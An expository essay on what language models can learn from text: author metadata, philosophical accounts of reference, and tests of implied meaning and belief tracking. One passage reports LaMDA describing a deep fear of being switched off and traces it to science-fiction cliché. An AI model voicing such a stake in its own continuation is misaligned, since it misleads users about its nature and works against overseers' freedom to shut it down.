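Training with labels may make a model worse at inferring the same information from text alone. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden properties the researchers had chosen. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from short unlabelled prompts than models trained without them, but caught up when the prompts were longer. Similarly, a model that always receives the author's profession during training may be worse at recognising nurses from how they write.

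None of these experiments attached the author's name. Gao and colleagues cite a separate 2022 model by Bhuwan Dhingra and others that was trained with timestamps to keep track of when facts were true. A 2019 date on the nurse's text would rule out the pandemic as her subject, but it would reveal little about her as a person.

### What raters add

Preference training adds human judgements about a model's responses. A rater who prefers one explanation of night-shift pay to another reveals something about what she likes to read, but nothing about the nurse on the forum. Her choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit of information, so a million choices carry at most 125 kilobytes. These choices can still change a model's behaviour considerably, because they only have to select among ways of writing that the model has already learned.

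Ratings can reward correct inferences about the person who wrote a request. Suppose someone asks "What does a cannula do?" and receives one response suited to a worried patient and another suited to a student nurse. If she chooses between them, her choice is evidence of what she wanted, which her question left unclear. Bender and Koller's octopus could not get this kind of feedback by listening to the cable. If a hired stranger chooses instead, his choice adds only his guess about her.

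Developers can also attach scores to documents that people have written. Gao and colleagues cite work by Tomasz Korbak and others that placed such scores before documents in pretraining. Each score predicts how a reader would judge the text. Like the vote count on the nurse's reply, it gives the model no information about the writer's reasons for writing.

### Does a longer text make author information redundant?

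In the earlier example of two writers who differ over "colour" and "lorry", knowing which of them is writing saves an average of 0.48 bits when predicting the word for the vehicle, before any text is written. This falls to 0.19 bits after one word like "colour" and 0.05 bits after three, because by then the writer is nearly always clear from the text.

More generally, suppose there are N possible authors and A stands for the true one. The savings from knowing A, added up over a whole document, satisfy

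$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A; w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) = I(A; w_1, \dots, w_T) \le \log_2 N$$

Even with 8 billion possible authors, the author's identity carries at most about 33 bits of information, an average of 0.033 bits per token in a 1,000-token document.

This limit applies to an ideal predictor that already has a full description of how each person writes. A real model may miss clues in a long text and so still predict better when given facts about the author. The experiments on people's earlier posts varied how much history the model received, and the web-address experiments varied the length of prompts without labels. Neither measured how much the same fact about an author improves prediction after 50 words of text and after 5,000.

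The limit also assumes that the fact stays the same throughout the document. The nurse's profession won't change while she writes to her sister, but her mood may. If she gets a call halfway through telling her that a patient has died, nothing she has already written could have revealed it. Someone who knows about the call can predict the next paragraph better than someone who has only the letter, at least until she mentions the death or her tone changes.

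## Whether a model's words refer to anything

Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing it picks out reference. Suppose a model trained only on text writes that Florence Nightingale ran the nursing at an army hospital in Scutari. The people who wrote the training text got her name from other people, who got it from people who had known her. The model got the name from that text, along with many sentences containing it. Does the name in the model's sentence refer to her, or is it only a string of letters that readers take for her name?

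Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of what speakers intend. Two other accounts are more favourable to models. One is that what a word refers to depends on the community that uses it, so a newcomer can pick up the reference along with the word. The other is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations.

### Elms, beeches and an ant

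In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet if he had pointed at an elm and said "That's a beech", he would have been wrong, which is possible only if his word "beech" referred to beeches. Putnam's explanation was that ordinary speakers rely on the few experts who can tell the trees apart.

Saul Kripke gave a related account of names. Somebody names a baby, other people learn the name and pass it on, and the chain may run for centuries. Such views are forms of externalism, which holds that things outside a speaker's head determine what the speaker's words refer to. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies externalism to computers, arguing that we can't learn what "Paris" is about by studying only the person who says "John is in Paris", or only the computation inside a machine.

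Putnam also imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He denied that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him and didn't intend to draw anybody. A text-only model falls somewhere between the ant and the man who mixes up his trees. Its sentences about Churchill are connected to him through the people who heard him and wrote about him, but it may have no more intention of referring to him than the ant had. The ant lacks both the connection and the intention, so we can't tell from this example which of them matters, and much of the dispute about models' words is over that question.

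### Inheriting a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that models may well be closer to the man than to the ant. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a word refers to depends on its history in a community of speakers. It doesn't depend on what the person using it believes about the thing, or on whether he has ever come across it.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
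3. So if a model belongs to a community whose use of a name goes back to the name's bearer, the name refers to that bearer when the model uses it.
4. Models such as ChatGPT use language much as members of the community do, which is some evidence that they belong to it.
5. Therefore their words may refer.

They support premise 1 with the case of Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be saying something true about Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone.

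They also use Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used it for.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved their conclusion, and they call it a tricky question whether models belong to our speech community. The evidence in premise 4 is also better for chatbots than for base models, which don't take part in conversations. Another difficulty is that a model learns from many communities. British and American gardeners use "robin" for different birds, and it isn't obvious which bird a model's "robin" refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this may leave the reference of some of a model's words indeterminate,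 and add that human speakers have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can pass through text but thinks that a chain of past uses leaves too much unexplained. For example, models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. A chain of past uses links each city to the same name, so something in the model has to use the rest of the passage to select the right city.

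Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has been confined to a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages read from his brainwaves. In time he writes "Get me out of here!" and repeats Luke's mistake about Peano, and most people would say he was talking about Peano. The example is a good reason to think that reference doesn't require sight or touch. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so it doesn't show that something without wants or intentions could also refer.

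### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke's own account of how people borrow names is stricter than premise 1. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke required anyone who learns a name from someone else to intend to use it for the same thing that person did. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

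Mandelkern and Linzen think that some such intention may be necessary, but only an undemanding one. A toddler who asks for "Grandma" refers to her grandmother without having any thoughts about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have even an intention like the toddler's. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) bases its objection to them on this open question. It argues that externalism shows that people can intend to refer to something they know nothing about, but not that anyone can refer without intending to.

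Ostertag also argues that history alone cannot determine what a word refers to. "Water" refers to H₂O, not oxygen. But every drop of water anyone ever named contained oxygen, so any chain leading back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve this, because they also handle oxygen whenever they handle water, and what they count as water varies between experiments.

This counts against the view that causal history alone fixes what a word refers to. An externalist can still answer that the people who first used the word meant the liquid, not one of its ingredients, and that later speakers inherit that reference. Luke didn't have to settle whether "Peano" named a man or the man's left foot, so perhaps a model doesn't have to settle such questions either. Kripke's condition is harder to avoid because it applies to each new borrower, and it is difficult to say what would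 count as evidence that a model has such a slight intention.

### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism itself. As internalists, they think the meaning of words depends on concepts and grammar in the minds of the people using them. On this view, two people can communicate because their individual languages overlap enough, not because they share words with fixed ties to objects. Like the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that it is people, rather than words, who refer to things.

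Their most useful objection is that names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water", make up only a small part of a language. "Democracy" and "love" have histories too, but those histories don't lead back to anything a person could have pointed at. Words like "I", "here" and "now" depend on who is speaking, where and when. In the nurse's letter to her sister, the "I" in "I'm at the desk on the ward" refers to her. If a base model produces a new letter with the same words, nothing connects the "I" with her, and there is no other nurse for it to refer to. So a model might inherit a reference for "Florence Nightingale" but not for "I".

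Baggio and Murphy also ask whether anything of philosophical interest would follow if a model became fluent by training on pictures of ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences. They consider the answer fairly obvious. But Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that such a model's words would refer to nothing, because accidental trails lack the history that ordinary text has.

A stronger argument is that Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data. The reader treats them differently because she suspects that Luke intended something, so Baggio and Murphy locate the difference in her internal state. This explains how readers tell the two apart, but the message and the trail may also differ in where they came from, just as a forged banknote can look exactly like a real one and still be a forgery because of its origin.

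Baggio and Murphy want to avoid concluding that a model's text is about nothing. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano referred to nobody, we could call its mistakes false only under interpretations that readers supplied. They grant early on that the externalist claim is valid for a narrow class of words, but later say that neither models nor their words can refer. They suggest that a model's summary of research on electrons is still about electrons, as it would be if a person had written it, although the model does not refer to electrons. For someone checking whether the summary is true, being about electrons is much the same as referring to them, so part of the disagreement is over which term to use.

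### Libraries and Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a model's words could refer even if the model belongs to no community and intends nothing. They develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. They call this view bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", she refers to the poet. The name on a photocopy of her page also refers to him, even if the page blew into a faulty copier and was copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the copy's reference derivative because it depends on hers.

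Unlike a photocopier, a model produces new sentences. Suppose a program copies single words at random from a library and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word still refers, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order by chance. Another program might take that sentence from a book and replace the name, printing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the original writer's sentence structure.

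A sentence can be grammatical but unintelligible, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models preserve the intelligibility of their training text in their output, so a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. On this account, even a new sentence can get its meaning from the people who wrote the training text.

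Newly coined names are harder to explain because the model has no earlier use of them to copy. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think this is plausibly Robespierre, whom presumably nobody had called Marion Starlight before.

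The name could still get its reference from some person's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in post-training.** Models without such training could probably do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** It would be odd if the same model's words were meaningful when one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless when another built it to measure the probability of sentences.
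- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A random process might produce the same prompt, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising, but a reader can also make sense of marks that the wind has left in the sand, and those mean nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it would be simpler to suppose that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should become more confident that models have intentions.

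The behaviour needs checking first, as they acknowledge. Much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. Researchers could adapt Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. They would ask who Marion Starlight is straight after the model coins the name, before it has given any facts, and regenerate the answer a hundred times. If the answer was always Robespierre, the supposed intention would have predicted it. If the answers also included Napoleon and Joan of Arc, the choice of person was still open at that point, and the facts the model went on to generate would have narrowed it.

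### The shehnai and the dictionary

The relational account explains meaning through connections between linguistic forms, and doesn't depend on chains or communities. Durt quotes Christopher Manning's example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Manning says that someone who has held a shehnai has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and would have a richer one if she had also heard it played. Someone who knows only that it is like a traditional Indian oboe has some of the meaning too, because she can connect the word with India, reeds and playing music. Manning argues that if understanding meaning consists of understanding such networks of connections, language models undoubtedly learn meanings.

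Durt agrees that people can learn part of a word's meaning this way, and that nobody knows all of it. But the comparison with an oboe helps only a listener who already understands some of the words in it. Someone who knew "shehnai", "oboe", "reed" and every other word only through their relations to one another would, in his view, understand none of them. Things matter to people before they have any words. A child can learn "cat" from a single example because the animal is already part of her world and she already knows something about communicating with other people.

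This is close to what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. As Rhee describes it, Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of depending on the people who interpret them. Bender and Koller cite his example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language may eventually succeed, as people have deciphered ancient scripts, because she knows what sorts of things people use language to talk about. The dictionary would be useless to someone learning Chinese as a first language, and Harnad thought that a computer with nothing but symbols was in that position.

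Harnad's answer was to connect some basic words with the senses and build the rest from them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one if somebody has told her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The dictionary shows that relations between words don't by themselves connect any word with a thing, but once a few words have such connections, those relations can connect a new word too, as they do with "zebra".

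The dictionary example is also consistent with externalism. A man who knows only that a shehnai is some kind of instrument can ask for one in a music shop, and the shop assistant will know what he wants. His word refers to shehnais even though he couldn't recognise one. A text-only model's words might likewise refer to things through other people's use of them, and the model might learn a good deal from relations between words, yet still be unable to recognise a shehnai.

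Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, don't think a system needs senses to refer. According to Rhee, they require its internal states to carry information about something in the world and to have been selected for carrying it. Training on prediction may sometimes select such states, since states that track whatever produced the text can help predict it. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that a language model sending commands to a robot gains no new ability to refer merely because the robot moves.

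By this standard, the number in Radford and colleagues' network that tracked Amazon reviewers' opinions plausibly refers to something, because training favoured it for the information it carried.

### What text and pictures have in common

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gathers evidence that the relations between words match the relations between pictures to some extent. We wouldn't expect this if the relations between words reflected only habits of wording. The embedding, or vector, that a network learns for "cat" is uninformative by itself, and training the same network again would give a different one. The relations between vectors are more stable, with "cat" close to "kitten" and far from "truck". Researchers therefore measure the similarity of every pair of items within each of two networks and check whether the pairs that are alike in one are also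 alike in the other.

If the match is close enough, researchers can use it to pair words with pictures without any examples of correct pairs. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues tried this with language and vision models. With ten categories, there are about 3.6 million (10!) ways to pair the words with the pictures, and their method achieved up to 100% accuracy in a small trial. A version meant for larger problems sorted 51.1% of images correctly on a standard test where guessing would score 10%.

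The learner in Michael's reply to the octopus argument lacked the names of its hidden states. Matching by structure can supply those names, which strengthens his case that the missing part may be small. But this matching needs vectors from pictures as well as from text, so neither a text-only model nor the octopus has anything to match its words against.

Aho and colleagues tested a simulated learner that already knew both the word and the picture for some concepts. It had to match two new words with two new pictures, where guessing would be right half the time. It succeeded about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83. The study used the same technique, GloVe, to compute the vectors for words and pictures, which may explain some of the resemblance. The match was much weaker when He and colleagues compared two language models with recordings of brain activity in people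 listening to stories. The better model reached an average correlation of 0.086.

Some researchers have concluded that such networks are converging on a fundamental level of reality. Ramidi and Scharp reject this conclusion because the shared structure might instead come from the algorithms, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth. People produced all the data, and they photograph cats and trucks for some of the same reasons that they write about them.

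If Putnam is right, similar structure also can't determine what words refer to. Before chemistry, writings and photographs from Twin Earth could have been indistinguishable from ours. Models trained on each planet's records would arrange their vectors the same way, with "water" in the same place, but on Twin Earth the word would stand for XYZ. The structure does contain information about how rivers, rain and thirst are related, and those relations hold on both planets.

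### The name and the person the speaker means

In 1977, Kripke described two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other replies that he is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, but in a sense the speakers are referring to Smith, the man they are watching. Mandelkern and Linzen cite this distinction and confine their argument to what words refer to.

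Suppose their argument succeeds completely, and a model trains on a transcript of this conversation. If the model then uses the name, the name refers to Jones, as it did when the speakers used it. The model does not thereby learn that the speakers were looking at Smith. It could learn that only from other evidence, such as a later line in which one of them notices the mistake.

Speakers can also mean different things even when it is clear whom a name refers to. If a colleague reads the nurse's reply on the forum and posts "Another Florence Nightingale, I see", the name refers to the same woman whether the colleague admires the nurse or is mocking her. A model could have inherited that reference from thousands of other writers. To tell admiration from mockery, it would need evidence about this particular writer, perhaps from the rest of her post or how she usually talks about nurses who give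 advice.

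## What it would take to understand people rather than predict their words

"Another Florence Nightingale, I see" can be admiration or mockery, and faint praise can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose Priya is thinking of hiring a nurse called Tom and asks her friend Ruth, who used to work at the same hospital, what he was like. Ruth texts back, "He was always on time." Paul Grice gave a similar example, a letter recommending a philosophy student that mentions only his good English and regular attendance.

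A reader could do four different things with Ruth's message:

1. She could continue it plausibly, perhaps with "and he never missed a shift".
2. She could grasp what it seems to imply, which is that Tom isn't much of a nurse.
3. She could keep track of who believes what. Perhaps Ruth only drew up the rota and never saw Tom with a patient, while Priya thinks that the two of them worked side by side.
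4. She could take part in the exchange and help to clear up a misunderstanding. Priya might write "That bad?", and Ruth might answer "No! I only did the rota."

Predicting people's words well is weak evidence of understanding them. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, asking whether the respondent had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 answered in the first person, describing growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. A real respondent could easily have written this answer, but it was not a report of anyone's experiences.

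Still, training on prediction favors models that go further, at least to some extent. If the next line of a transcript is "That bad?", a model that has inferred what Ruth seemed to imply will give those words a higher probability. Whether a system that managed all four would also have conscious experiences is a separate question.

### Why the same words can imply different things

One family of theories treats a listener as reasoning backwards from the speaker's choice of words. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, mention several such theories, under the name of Rational Speech Act models. Say Priya starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Tom is a poor nurse. If he is good, Ruth would probably say so, and would mention only his punctuality 10% of the time. If he is poor, she would rather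 not put it in writing, and would mention only his punctuality 80% of the time. After reading the message, Priya should think

$$P(\text{poor} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.67$$

This assumes that Ruth knows how good a nurse Tom is. If she only did the rota, she would send the same text either way, and the chance that he is a poor nurse would stay at 20%. If Priya thinks Ruth is equally likely to have worked with Tom or to have only done the rota, there is a 90% chance that Ruth would send the message if Tom is poor and a 55% chance if he is good. The chance that he is poor is then 29%.

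So a reader needs the third achievement to do the second properly. But a reader can also take a short cut and learn only that "always on time", standing alone in a reference, is usually a bad sign. She will then think badly of Tom whatever Ruth's job was. She will be right quite often, so it is hard to tell from a test score which method a model uses.

### Tests of implied meaning

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can work out an implied yes or no. In one item, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers "I have to work". The researchers added "which means no" to one copy of this exchange and "which means yes" to another, and counted a model as right if it gave the first copy the higher probability. They used 600 exchanges, each in six wordings. When they couldn't see a model's probabilities, as with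 GPT-4, they had it answer yes or no. People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base models from eight families | 51% to 61% | 53% to 69% |
| Cohere's base model (52 billion parameters) | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| The same model after instruction tuning | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4, writing out its reasoning first | not tested | 86.5% |

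The two Cohere models are the most informative pair because, according to Ruis and colleagues, they differ only in instruction tuning. The base model had learned something about implied meaning from prediction alone, but the tuned model did much better once it had seen examples. The examples may not have taught it anything about implication, since it did just as well when their answers were chosen at random. The researchers think the examples mostly showed it the format. A base model may likewise contain more information about implied meaning than its score on such a test suggests.

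Extra training on dialogue didn't help. BlenderBot, which was trained this way, scored 53%. It is a small model, so this doesn't prove that transcripts of conversations are useless, but they weren't enough.

The researchers also sorted some of the items by how much they depend on the situation. "Some", in answer to "You know all these people?", implies "not all of them" in almost any situation. "I've gotta get up early" implies "no" only because the question was whether to stay for a nightcap, and "always on time" belongs to this second kind too. People and models both did worse on the second kind. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's tuned model came mostly from the first kind, and the two models scored about the same on the second.

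In another exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 got this wrong in all six wordings when it answered directly, but right in five of them when it first wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4 evidently had the information it needed but didn't use it when answering directly.

A yes-or-no test can miss much of what a reply implies. Ruis and colleagues imagine Esther asking to borrow a stapler and Juan answering "Here's the key to my office", which implies that she may borrow it, that it is in the office and that the office is locked. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of understanding with multiple-choice questions about why someone had said something. They compared seven models, from the small version of GPT-2 to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, with 374 people on seven kinds of material, such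 as white lies, irony and metaphor. In one story, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane says that the latte is unbelievable here. The right answer is that Jane doesn't want to discuss it, and one of the wrong answers is that the man makes unbelievable lattes.

GPT-2, the only pure next-token predictor in the group, did no better than chance, but it was also the smallest model. The largest models beat chance on nearly everything and were sometimes almost as accurate as people. Text-davinci-002's mistakes, like people's, were mostly literal readings of what the speaker said. The models were weakest on jokes, irony and remarks like Jane's, where a speaker does something the listener doesn't expect. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline from five options 55% of the time.

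When Hu and colleagues removed the stories, the models and the people both lost the most accuracy on irony, which suggests that both had been using the situation. But when the researchers shuffled the words of the stories instead, the three best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. Shuffling makes it hard to tell who said what to whom, so the models may have relied partly on which words were present, much as a reader might guess the answer about Tom from seeing "reference", "polite" and "unfortunately" in any order. Nobody gave the shuffled stories to people, who might also have done better than expected.

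Hu and colleagues see two possible explanations for the models' successes. The models may have learned only cues in the wording, or they may have developed a rough way of representing people's mental states because it helps with prediction, as Andreas argued. Text would support some of this second kind of learning. After "It's cold in here", writers often mention that somebody closed the window, but they seldom explain why a character told a white lie. The experiments can't establish which explanation is right, although the results from the shuffled stories somewhat favour the first.

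None of these models is newer than 2023. GPT-4 had already reached the human average on Ruis and colleagues' test, so a high score by a current model would add little. Both studies tested models only as readers. A model could interpret faint praise correctly and still accidentally write a reference that makes a good nurse sound bad. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) examines this difference between models as listeners and as speakers.

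### Who believes what

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, describes a typical test of belief tracking. One character moves an object from A to B while another is away. The model must say where the object is (B) and where the absent character thinks it is (A). One researcher claimed that instruction-tuned models had mastered such tasks, but when others soon added simple controls, the models' scores fell below chance. In one control, somebody tells the absent character about the move, so both answers should be B.

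Guessing would produce a score near chance, so a score below chance suggests a systematic error. These models seem to have learned that people who were out of the room still believe what they believed before, and to have applied this rule where it no longer held. A model that made the same error would predict that Priya doesn't know about the rota because she never worked at the hospital, even if an earlier message showed Tom telling her.

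Tracking beliefs also requires a correct record of the facts, and Mahowald and colleagues note that models of the time sometimes failed to keep one for even two sentences. One continued "Arthur doesn't own a dog" with "The dog is brown". To address this, some researchers attached a separate program that recorded where everything was and what each character believed. This can make the whole system more reliable, but it isn't evidence that the language model has learned to keep such a record itself.

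These results are also old, and models that write out long chains of reasoning may well pass the tests that earlier ones failed. A harder test would separate belief from knowledge. Suppose Ruth is sure that Tom trained in Leeds, but his file says York. A model that has read the file should answer "Leeds" when asked where Ruth believes he trained, and "no" when asked whether she knows where he trained. It has to ignore the file for the first question and use it for the second. To rule out shortcuts, experimenters would need many versions of the story that differ only in who has seen the file.

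### When a model speaks for a group

Someone who can't ask a particular night nurse what he thinks might ask a model to answer as a night nurse would. Researchers and companies have an obvious reason to replace survey respondents this way, but a bias in the training text makes it risky. People rarely state which groups they belong to but often name the groups they write about.

Suppose night nurses write 1,000 posts in a corpus and use the phrase "night nurse" in only 20 of them. Patients, relatives and novelists use the phrase in another 200 posts. Then about 91% of the posts containing the phrase come from people who are not night nurses. A model that learns what usually appears near the phrase mostly learns how other people see night nurses.

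A model can avoid some of this. The first-person "I'm a night nurse" is better evidence that a nurse is writing than "the night nurse came in", and a model that detects the difference can give more weight to posts by nurses. But novelists write in the first person too. If the label is the problem, a model should portray nurses better when given a few unlabelled paragraphs by a real nurse than when given only the words "night nurse", which researchers could test. Altenburger and colleagues found that stating a friendship often made Llama's comments less like real ones. That is consistent with a problem of this kind, though they studied relationships and not groups.

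Computers are an extreme case, because until recently people wrote almost everything there was to read about what a computer might feel. A Google engineer became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient after it answered a question about its fears by describing a very deep fear of being switched off. Durt and colleagues trace the answer to a cliché. In the film *2001*, the ship's computer tells an astronaut that it is afraid as he shuts it down, and human writers have imagined the same fear in many other works of science fiction.

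Durt and colleagues add that models tend towards clichés because training favours frequent combinations of words. This tendency would hide differences within a group even if its members wrote all the text. If 60% of nurses complain about night shifts and 40% like them, a model that always gives the most common answer will produce only complaints. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities would produce favourable answers about 40% of the time, if the model had estimated the proportions correctly.

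### Common ground and repair

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation know, and know that they share. It isn't enough that each of them happens to know it:

| What they know about Ruth only having done the rota | What Ruth may mean by "always on time" | What Priya will conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Priya doesn't know, but Ruth thinks she does | That's all I can tell you | Tom is a poor nurse |
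| Both know, and each knows that the other does | That's all I can tell you | Nothing about his nursing |
| Priya knows, but Ruth thinks she doesn't | Don't hire him | Ruth is hinting at something she can't know |

Priya knows the same fact about the rota in the last two cases, but Ruth's belief about Priya is different, which turns an honest remark into an attempt to mislead.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used the word "grounding" for the work people do to keep their common ground up to date. This differs from Harnad's grounding of symbols in the senses. A speaker looks for signs that the other person has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, such as a nod, an "mm" or a sensible next remark. If the signs suggest a misunderstanding, one of them tries to correct it. Priya's "That bad?" is useful to Ruth because it shows her how Priya has taken the message.

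Ruth can then withdraw the implication without contradicting herself, since Tom was always on time. Philosophers call this property of implied meaning cancelability, and *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) studies it in models that follow instructions interactively. The listener has to give up one conclusion, keep everything else, and notice that the correction concerns Ruth's knowledge and so affects anything else Ruth has said about the staff.

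A training corpus contains many repairs, in which people correct a misunderstanding, and a model can learn from them which remarks people tend to misread, but the misunderstandings are other people's. Suppose Ruth tells Priya about a job candidate, and the model predicts during training that Priya will reply "Great, I'll hire him". If Priya wrote something else, the model's loss goes up, but it gets no information about how Ruth would have reacted to the wrong guess.

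### The argument that understanding requires taking part

Bisk and colleagues base their case for social interaction on this difference. They argue that a learner has to use words and see what happens to learn what they do to people. A toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" learns the force of the word from the reaction. "Don't be a fool!" may sound playful to one person and hurt another who once struggled at school, and a speaker can't tell which of them she is talking to from general facts about the phrase. By their definition, a learner has reached the social level only if it needs a person's cooperation to achieve its goals. They also want the learner to persist over time and accumulate its own experiences.

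In an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, somebody has written "BULL" on the fence of a large field. A passer-by who understands this will infer that somebody meant to warn her and that there is a dangerous animal on the other side of the fence. The word alone states none of this, so understanding it involves inferring a purpose. But the example doesn't show that only a participant can learn to make that inference, since text can describe such signs and what people do when they see them.

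Durt and colleagues reach a similar position through philosophy. They hold that meaning arises from how a community uses language in dealing with the world, and that people use words to guide their own thoughts and feelings as well as to report them. A corpus records only the part of that use that was written down or transcribed, and readers supply much of the rest. They therefore distinguish between understanding a text and understanding it as somebody's utterance. Priya could understand the sentence "He was always on time" if she found it on a scrap of paper, but to understand it as Ruth's, she has to connect it with Ruth.

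Durt and colleagues claim that we don't need to credit models with understanding, because patterns in human writing already explain the models' output. People also repeat stock phrases without much thought, so much of what they write is easy to imitate. Unlike Bender and Koller, Durt and colleagues don't claim that form and meaning are too separate for a model to get from one to the other. They also deliberately avoid arguing that some ability is unique to humans.

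This explains the pandemic answer and LaMDA's fear well, but it works less well when the stock phrase gives the wrong answer. If a model reads that Ruth only did the rota, and therefore stops treating her message as criticism, it can't be relying on a pattern that links "always on time" with bad references. It might be relying on a more abstract pattern about what people can and can't know. It would be fair to call this a pattern in language use, but then it is hard to say what people have that isn't also a pattern.

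The claim that understanding requires taking part also has two versions. One is that nobody can learn to understand people without dealing with them. Experiments can test this by measuring how well models that have only read about people do at the second and third achievements. The other is that dealing with people is part of what it means to understand them. No reading test score could refute that version, and it is true by definition for the fourth achievement, since nobody can repair a conversation without taking part in it.

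### Form, function and degrees of understanding

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional competence, which makes it possible to describe mixed results without deciding whether a model "really" understands. Formal competence is knowing a language's grammar, its idioms and enough about word meanings to tell which words fit where. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of what has happened so far and a sense of what other people are thinking. Continuing Ruth's message in good English mostly takes formal competence, but working out why she wrote it takes functional competence too, although Mahowald and colleagues think some kinds of implied meaning may belong under formal competence.

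The distinction comes from studies of the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left half, responds when people read or listen to sentences, but not when they do sums or think about somebody's state of mind. People with severe damage to language may lose nearly all their words and still play chess and handle complicated social situations. If social understanding can survive with almost no language, a system could also have excellent language and patchy social understanding. Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that a system that uses language well must think well, or that one that thinks badly must be bad at language.

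Language models have learned the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", and can tell correct uses of it from incorrect ones. But when researchers added that the syntax was better, models had trouble concluding that the semantics was better too. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe such cases as mastering form without the function that goes with it, though they reject the view that models learn nothing of interest about language.

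In their review, Mahowald and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model could gain functional competence by learning from language. They point out that people put a great deal of social knowledge into words, and that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late. But a child cut off from language misses conversations as well as information, so a supporter of the participation argument could cite the same finding.

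Brain studies can't establish how a network has to be organised. Mahowald and colleagues suspect that models would benefit from separate parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, as people have, but they accept that a differently built system could behave the same way. Their assessment covers models only up to about GPT-4, so it is more useful for deciding which abilities researchers should measure separately than for judging what current models can do.

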